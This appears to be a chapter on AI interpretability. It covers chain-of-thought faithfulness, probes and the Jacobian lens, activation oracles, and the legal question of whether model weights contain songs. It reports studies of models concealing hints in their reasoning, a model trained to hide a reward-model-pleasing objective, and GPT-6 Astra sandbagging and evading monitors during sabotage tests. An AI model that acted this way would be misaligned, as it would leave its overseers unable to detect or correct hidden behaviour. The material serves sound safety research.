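Interventions mostly support the traced account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size for the sum but ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is not exact.

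The last-digit features were also active in text that didn't look like a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The feature for 6 + 9 was active here, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic and doesn't just respond to written sums.

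The calculation can also be described in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers and described addition in terms of circles, much like the clock method for modular addition. Neither account involves carrying a 1, and Ameisen and colleagues, who mention the study, think the two fit together.

The model learned to add because adding correctly improved its predictions, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain how they add. Nothing in that training rewarded it for matching the explanation to its own calculation, so it would be unfair to call the explanation a lie. People don't always describe their own reasoning accurately either, but a teacher who asks a pupil to show her working can usually assume that she used the method she wrote down.

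### Hints that go unmentioned

The model wrote its account of how it added 36 and 59 after it had answered. Reasoning models instead write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can be part of how they reach the answer. Researchers can therefore test whether the text accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

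One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers working with Claude models cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded passages. If the answer stays the same after the second half of the reasoning is deleted, the model probably didn't need that half. The degree of faithfulness that experimenters find varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

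Researchers can also test whether a model's chain of thought reports what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again and add, for example, that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* describes one such experiment with three early reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1). When the hint changed their answers, these models mentioned it substantially more often than comparable models without reasoning training, but the experiment used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions.

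Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it probably can't compute, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that leads to 4. Their graph of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match it. With the square root of 64, which the model can compute, it wrote 8 whatever the hint.

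The model built its guess to agree with the user, but its written working looked like an ordinary calculation with a wrong number in it. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they admit that the example is somewhat artificial. They also could not explain why the model used the hint, because their method did not trace attention.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, without planted hints. If someone asks a model whether one river is longer than another, and then asks again with the rivers swapped, at most one answer can be yes. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and supported it with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but they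 still did it.

### Whether written reasoning is good enough for monitoring

AI companies also have another program read a model's chain of thought and raise an alarm if the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. The text need not describe every step, but it must contain enough to reveal the misbehaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can be accurate about everything it mentions and still leave out a fact the monitor needs. According to *Lie to Me*, monitorability varies sharply between families of models.

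In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release, says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed document from the same release, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and says it held for most lengths of output.

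OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. The results therefore show what the model can do when instructed, not that it hides things on its own. They still matter because monitoring should work even if a model tries to hide something. OpenAI also has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in a product it is launching.

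Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post cited by *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that chains of thought may be highly informative even if they are unfaithful. There is good reason to think so. A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without reasoning, so it can use the hint without mentioning it. A task that needs many steps is much harder to complete without writing out the working. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it writes the next token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to store its intermediate results in the text and read them back. Experiments with simple hints therefore test chains of thought on tasks where the model needs them least.

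The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were carrying out a long and complicated operation that they would need to write things down to complete. That may be why their reasoning was so useful to the investigators.

The argument has limits. The Dallas example shows that even a small model can take two steps without writing anything, and a network with more layers may manage more. A model that has to write down its intermediate results could also write them in a form people can't read. OpenAI looked for such hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, found no evidence of them, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Doing badly on purpose is one such task, because a model that knows the right answer needs hardly any reasoning to give a wrong one. OpenAI says auditors will need methods for these cases that don't depend on reading the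 chain of thought.

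## What information a model contains

A language model may be able to name a minor poet's birthplace because its training text mentioned it. It can also name the birthplace of a character the user invented two sentences ago. People would say the model has the information in both cases, but it is in different places. The poet's birthplace is in the parameters and stays there between conversations, while the character's is only in the activations and lasts no longer than the conversation.

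A model's parameters may store a fact that is absent from its activations. If someone asks the model for a soup recipe, for example, a researcher has no reason to expect the activations to contain information about a poet the model learned about in training. The parameters contain a lot of information about soup, but none about this particular request.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built some models with a secret in their parameters and others with a secret in the prompt. The first group learned a secret word, such as "moon", through extra training. These models give hints about the word but never say it, and since it isn't in the prompt, it has to come from the parameters. The second group receives a different coded instruction in each prompt and follows it without revealing it.

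### Why Shannon's measure is too weak

The standard measure of information comes from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. The information that X gives about Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. In the two-switch network, let X be the switches and Y the correct output. If all four inputs are equally likely, Y is 1 half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The switches determine the output, so H(Y | X) is 0 and the switches provide 1 bit of information about Y.

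A layer that replaces the two switch values with their sum and their difference keeps all the information in its input, because the original values can be recovered. For example, adding the sum and the difference and halving the result gives the first switch value. The same is true of any layer that can be inverted, even an untrained one with random weights. By Shannon's measure, an X-ray's pixels already contain everything a network could work out from them about the patient's lungs, and processing can only lose information. Almost every layer would therefore count as containing information about pneumonia.

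*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. But an officer who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the all-powerful reader with a limited one. They write V for the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method, f, takes x and gives a probability to every possible y. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

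H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

The term −log f[x](y) is a penalty: zero if the method gave the true answer a probability of 1, and larger the less likely it had considered that answer. Usable information is the improvement that X makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means the reader gets no input and has to guess from general frequencies. If V includes every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's measure.

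The two-switch example shows how much the reader matters. Suppose a reader can only take a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and turn the result into a probability. If it receives the raw switch values, its best prediction is always that both outputs are equally likely, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty. If it receives the activations h1 and h2 instead, it can compute h1 − 2 × h2 and predict the output with near certainty.

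| What the reader receives | Shannon information about the correct output | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| The switches, x1 and x2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The activations, h1 and h2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The layer has created a bit of usable information, but it has also discarded some of its input. Its activations are the same whichever single switch is on, so they can't be used to tell which one it was. The other network, with its two one-sided detectors, preserves which single switch is on but can't distinguish "both on" from "both off". The two networks therefore contain different information, even though they always give the same outputs.

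*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. A representation can hold a lot of information about something, but in a form so tangled that a given reader can use little of it. The average can also hide individual cases, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples. It is negative when the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

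A claim that a network contains a piece of information must specify who or what could extract it, much as Humphreys's definition of opacity requires a person and a time. The rest of the network is an especially important case. Each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so that layer could easily use any information that a weighted sum can pick out, though it may not do so.

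### Probes and what they might be memorising

To estimate usable information, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, label each input with the property, and train the probe on this data. Then they test the probe on new inputs. The kind of probe they choose determines V.

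Probes became common in research on grammar. Suppose a probe reads the activations for each word in a sentence and correctly predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. The network may have computed the word's grammatical role. But the activations also identify the word itself, so a probe with enough parameters could instead learn a list in which "walk" is a verb and "table" is a noun.

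John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it in two steps. First, the researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become a preposition. Then they relabel all their sentences accordingly and train the probe again. The network can't have learned these labels, so if the probe predicts them well, it must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference selectivity:

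selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, simple probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to thermometers, as other researchers had.

The check also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results for a new kind of probe. The probe got 74.48 percent of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which would make it the least selective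 probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. To explain the conflict, the paper questions whether random labels measure only the probe's own ability.

Researchers still use control tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, high selectivity indicates the network represents the property, while low selectivity leaves the question open. Many recent probes avoid the original worry because researchers don't fit them to individual labels. Instead, they average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of text, such as requests the model refuses and requests it accepts, and take the difference between the averages as a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues that this newer work lacks the discipline of the older literature, and runs two controls, one with shuffled labels and one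 with random directions.

### Information the network has and information it uses

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is available. It would have detected the sixth circle in the network that adds modulo 113, although the network barely uses that circle. To learn what information a network uses, researchers have to change the information and see how the output changes.

The best-known example is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network on lists of moves, only to predict a legal next move. They gave it neither the rules nor any description of the board. Using probes, they could read from its activations what was on each square. They then altered the activations until the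 probes showed a different board, and the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for positions that can't arise in a real game, so the network wasn't merely recalling games from its training.

Li's team needed probes with a hidden layer because weighted sums did badly at distinguishing black discs from white. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that weighted sums worked well for determining whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if neither is true. Working out colour from these two facts is therefore the two-switch problem with the output reversed, which no weighted sum can solve. The model contained the information the first probes were looking for, but represented it by whose disc it was instead of by colour.

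### Words a model is ready to say

Researchers who probe a model trained on Othello can check their results against the board. Nobody has a comparable list of what a language model might represent, and a probe can detect only what someone thought to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to overcome this limitation by using the model's own vocabulary as the list.

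They measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's final activations, at that point in the text and at every later point, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one table of numbers per layer, J, which stands in for all the layers that follow. The readout for an activation h is

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into token scores. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of slopes. Each word has a direction in the space of activations. Combinations of a few of these directions, usually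 at most 25, make up what they call the J-space.

Neither the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, "8", mentions a spider, but the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers measured how far the activations lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, the answer became "6". They repeated the swap on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. It produced the answer that fit the substituted concept in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

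Another experiment separates what a model contains from what it uses. For 90 such questions, the researchers represented the unstated step as the average of activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this average into the part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of its variation, and the remainder, then swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
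|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61 percent |
| The remainder | 28 percent |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6 percent |

A probe trained on these activations could get most of its signal from the remainder, which had little effect on the answer except through the J-space.

Whether a model uses the information it contains also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the model's internal direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. When they asked the model to name a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the readout in both cases, so the same word at the same strength can affect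 one answer but not another.

A model can also use information that does not appear in the readout. When researchers asked a model to continue a text with lines of even length, it broke its own line at about the right place, which it could hardly do without some representation of length, yet no number appeared in the readout. When they asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks. An auditor who looked only at the readout while the model was writing would have wrongly concluded that it was not tracking line length.

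The swaps also fail fairly often. In one test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. The answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The lens can miss concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readouts in the first third of the network are mostly noise.

Removing the strongest J-space directions did little harm to multiple-choice answers or judgments of sentiment, but it badly damaged multi-step reasoning. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. But in the paper, removing these directions lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

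The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few items at a time available to many processes. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) comments on that comparison, after several rounds of questions that partly shaped the study while it was under way. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences. The findings about what the model uses don't depend on the answer, because they rest on swapping directions and checking the model's answers.

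### Activations put into sentences

A list of single words can be read in many ways. "Leverage", for example, might come from a physics problem or a plan for blackmail. Other researchers therefore train a language model to describe activations in sentences.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They insert activations from the original into the copy's prompt, in place of some of the words, and add a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions are about the original model's instructions, while others ask for a classification or for the words just before or after the activations. Researchers can then ask the trained copy, called an activation oracle, any question.

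Researchers can test oracles on the models with secrets because the answers are known. An oracle identified the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. Cywiński and colleagues had got their best results without looking inside the model, by beginning a message in the user's place with words such as "The secret is" and having the model write the rest. Oracles equalled or beat such methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

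An oracle also produces a fluent answer whether or not the activations support one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that the answers come with no measure of confidence. For free-text answers, they got the best estimate of confidence by querying the oracle twenty times and counting how often its answers agreed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that it is absent.

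Asking questions about an activation requires someone to think of them first, and a leading question can prompt an invented answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a method that needs no question. They train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and the reported versions recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation.

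That reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries. Afterwards, they checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

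The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these statements against the text, but they had no such check on statements about what the model was thinking, which are the kind people most want.

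*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the concern that a text can identify an activation without describing it, as a shelf mark identifies a library book. It cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Simple probes on the same activations still classified them better than the descriptions did.

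The best evidence for a description therefore comes from outside the method. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before that word appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, searched for it and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The descriptions had led them to a mistake in the data that they could confirm independently.

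### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The faulty data in that case turned up because someone had noticed odd behaviour. Finding something that a model conceals is a harder test. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. The researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 peculiar preferences shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide this. They wanted the model to seek high scores from reward models at the user's expense.

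Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective. This supports the case for giving auditors more than chat access. It doesn't show how much the weights contributed, though, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented study.

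Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later separated the two, using AI agents instead of human teams and a version of the same model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model contained information about the preferences as a documented flaw in reward models, not just notice that the model had a preference for chocolate.

| What the agents had | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversation and written descriptions of activations, no training data | Some succeeded |
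| Conversation and a sparse autoencoder, no training data | No reliable benefit from the autoencoder |
| Full training data | Descriptions raised the success rate |
| Only the first stage of the training data | Search alone worked well, and descriptions added nothing |

The first row matters most because it shows that the activations themselves can reveal the objective. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read a description that called this a known bias of reward models. The last row shows that more data does not always help. The first stage contained the invented study, and agents who searched for "reward model" found it almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they tended to search the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

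The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular preferences. An auditor who had picked the later layer might have missed the connection between those preferences and reward models.

Gurnee and colleagues used their word lists to examine a model with the same hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. A fact stored in the parameters was therefore active even in unrelated conversations. However, the researchers knew the objective, so they knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice them among "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Gurnee and colleagues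 also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised form of misbehaviour without involving the J-space, as it does when handling line breaks.

### Whether the weights contain the songs

Within a week of each other in November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a model's parameters contain works from its training data.

GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT would reproduce them in response to simple requests, such as asking for a song's lyrics by title. According to RTTNews, OpenAI argued that the system doesn't store specific texts but generates its output from probabilities. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that lyrics of that length and complexity couldn't come out by coincidence. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*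 reports that GEMA didn't have to identify which data in the model made up each song, because it was enough that the lyrics were in the weights and people could retrieve them. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes the court as finding that both "the memorisation in the language models" and the reproduction in the chatbot's answers infringed copyright.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claims about training, for lack of evidence that any of it took place in Britain. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that the remaining question was whether importing the model into Britain and distributing it there was a secondary infringement. That depended on whether the model was an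 "infringing copy". The judge accepted that something intangible could in principle be one, but found that this model was not. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, she held that training on the photographs had altered the weights, but that they had stored only patterns and features, never the photographs' visual information.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different statutes to different models and different evidence. But the Munich court gives the better account of what "contain" means. If a request gives only a song's title and the model outputs the full lyrics, most of the lyrics must have come from the parameters, because the request supplies only a few words and the program that runs the model supplies none. This is true even though no single parameter holds a line of the song, just as no single parameter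 holds "both switches are on" in the two-switch network. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the lyrics are usable information for a reader who has the model and can type the title.

In terms of information, storing a work and learning patterns from it are not clearly distinct, because a network could store a song entirely as patterns. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the London decision as one in which the model may produce images nearly identical to its training images and yet doesn't store them. If a short description is enough to reproduce a particular photograph in detail, the model must contain the details that the description leaves out.

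That reasoning applies to one work at a time. A model that can reproduce nine songs may have kept little more than the general subject of a tenth, and a near-copy of one photograph does not show what the model kept of the millions of others. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the German decision covers only the nine lyrics at issue. The reasoning also does not show that the London judge misread the law, because Parliament may have meant something narrower by "copy" than information that someone can recover.

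Hogan Lovells' case summaries, *GEMA v. OpenAI* and *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, list appeals against both rulings as pending. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and MME (2026) expects that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal the same month. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, and quotes the court's view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models.

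A win for Getty might change less than the company hopes. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, points out that Stability AI's weights enter Britain only when someone downloads them. The web version uses the same weights on servers abroad, so it would presumably remain lawful.

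## Whether the opacity of deep learning can be removed

Engineers with full access to a large network still can't explain most of what it does, and people often call this opacity inherent. They may mean that nobody could ever remove it, that removing it would take too many resources, or only that nobody has removed it yet. These claims need different evidence. A proof that a question takes too many resources to answer doesn't show that it has no answer, and ten years of failed attempts are only weak evidence that later attempts will fail.

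### Whether an explanation could fit in a human mind

The usual argument for permanent opacity is that nobody can understand why a large network produced its output, because the output depends on billions of numbers and a person can think about only a handful of things at once. If this is right, large networks are opaque to people by nature, which is what Humphreys meant by essential opacity.

But the same argument would also imply that people can't understand many things they do understand. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet an engineer can design a bicycle pump by working with pressure, volume and temperature instead of individual molecules. Nobody could keep in mind all the parameters of the network that adds modulo 113, but a description of how it uses circles fits on a page, although specialists still dispute one of the steps. So the number of parameters matters less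 than whether someone can find a short description that leaves out little of importance.

Søgaard compares this to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Explaining a network is a similar problem, in which people look for the summary that makes this total as small as possible:

(difference between the summary and the network) + λ × (length of the summary)

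Here λ is the weight people give to length. If it is high, the best summary is short and often wrong, while if it is zero, no summary is better than a full copy of the network. Existing methods for shrinking networks still leave them far too long to read. Søgaard mentions methods that delete 95% of the parameters with only a small loss of performance, but that would still leave 50,000 parameters in a network that started with a million, and 140 billion in Kimi K3.

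The formula doesn't show how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott suspect that it loses a great deal. They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so big. They also argue that a model needs much of its complexity to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the cases where something dangerous happens.

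This is a good argument that no short account could cover everything a model does, but people seldom need one that does. Much of a language model's file presumably holds facts, such as state capitals and song lyrics. People may not need to learn these to understand how the model works, just as a reader can understand how an encyclopaedia is organised without learning its entries. Explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas takes a few sentences, and the explanation doesn't need to cover how the model writes poems. Nor does one person have to understand every part of an explanation. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but someone on the team can look up any part.

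Safety questions are harder to narrow down in this way. Whether a model would ever help someone build a weapon depends on how it behaves in every possible conversation, so a summary that leaves out the exceptions can't answer the question.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A short and accurate explanation may not be the only one. Outputs alone can't show which explanation is right, since max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) gives the same four answers as the two-switch network with the "both" detector but contains no such detector. Anyone who opens the two files can tell these networks apart, so this kind of ambiguity can be resolved by looking inside them.

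In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues reported that several explanations can still fit a network after people have examined its internals. They used logical functions and networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation, then applied two tests that interpretability researchers rely on. In the first, researchers check whether a part of the network can reproduce the whole network's output on its own. In the second, they replace an internal quantity with its value from a different input and check whether the output changes as it should if the network follows the proposed procedure. Méloux's team found several parts that each reproduced the whole network's output, and several ways to interpret the same part. More than one procedure passed the replacement test perfectly, and a single procedure could fit equally well in more than one place in the network.

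The two-switch network shows how this can happen. It is usually described as counting the switches that are on (h1) and subtracting 2 if both are on (h2), but the difference between the two activations also has a meaning.

| x1 | x2 | h1 (count) | h2 (both on) | h1 − h2 (at least one on) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
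| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, h1 − 2 × h2, is the same as (h1 − h2) − h2. So someone could equally say that the network checks whether at least one switch is on, then subtracts 1 if both are.

Both descriptions pass the replacement test. Suppose a researcher starts with both switches off and copies in a value from the case where both are on, leaving h2 at 0. If she copies the count, h1 and the output both become 2. If she copies the "at least one" value, they both become 1. Each result matches what the corresponding description predicts.

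These two descriptions hardly conflict, because anyone can convert one into the other, just as a surveyor can give a position in miles north and east or in miles north-east and south-east. One reason to prefer counting is that the network applies max(0, z) to each unit and never to the difference between them. Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found is more serious, because if two different sets of neurons each reproduce the output, they are not just two ways of writing the same numbers.

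Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control what the network does. That is reasonable for an engineer fixing a known fault, but less reassuring when two explanations agree on every test so far and differ on an input nobody has tried. Another reply is to demand more of explanations, either through stricter criteria or by requiring each one to pass several kinds of test. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza suggests that this can work, since researchers could check the two accounts' different predictions about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Nobody knows whether the ambiguity grows or shrinks in large networks. They have more parts that could match a wrong explanation by chance, but a richer task also provides more ways to show that the explanation is wrong.

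### What exact answers cost

The claim that explanations are too costly has theorems behind it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared kinds of model by how much work a computer must do to answer questions about them. Their models take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no decision. For a lender, the questions would be:

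- How few facts about the applicant would have to change to reverse the decision?
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of the applicant?
- If the lender knows only some of the facts, how many of the possible applicants who match them would get the loan?

A computer can answer the question about reversing the decision by trying every combination of facts. With 30 facts there are about a billion combinations, which a computer that tries a billion per second can get through in about a second. With 60 facts it would need more than 36 years. Computer scientists call a question easy if some method can answer it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They believe, but have not proved, that no such method exists for NP-hard questions or for those in the harder classes above them. In the table, "hard" means that the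 question belongs to one of these classes.

| Question | Decision tree | One weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Whether a given set of facts guarantees it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Number of matching applicants who get the loan | Easy | Hard, but easy to approximate | Hard, even to approximate |

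If a model is a single weighted sum, a program can rank the facts by how far changing each one would push the score towards the opposite decision, then change them in that order until the decision flips. In a network, a change that helps on its own can hurt when combined with another. In the two-switch network, for example, turning on either switch alone makes the output 1, but turning on both makes it 0.

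Networks are hard in general because their units can act as pieces of logic. The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not", and h2 in the two-switch network, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), computes "and". With enough of these units, a network can encode any logic puzzle. A method that quickly answered such questions for every network would therefore quickly solve every logic puzzle, and computer scientists have been looking for a method like that for half a century. Barceló and colleagues also found, under some further assumptions, that finding the fewest changes is harder for a network of 36 layers than for one of 6.

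Some questions are hard to answer even about decision trees. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a tree's decision is hard, and *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) proves that so is another simple question, about approvals that no single changed fact would reverse.

These questions are all about inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses similar questions about a network's internal parts. One is to find the smallest circuit, or set of neurons, that on its own gives the network's output for one particular input. Another is to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal would change that output. Both problems are NP-hard. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest. A circuit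 that works for every possible input is even harder to find. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a model on a set of test examples can fail on others.

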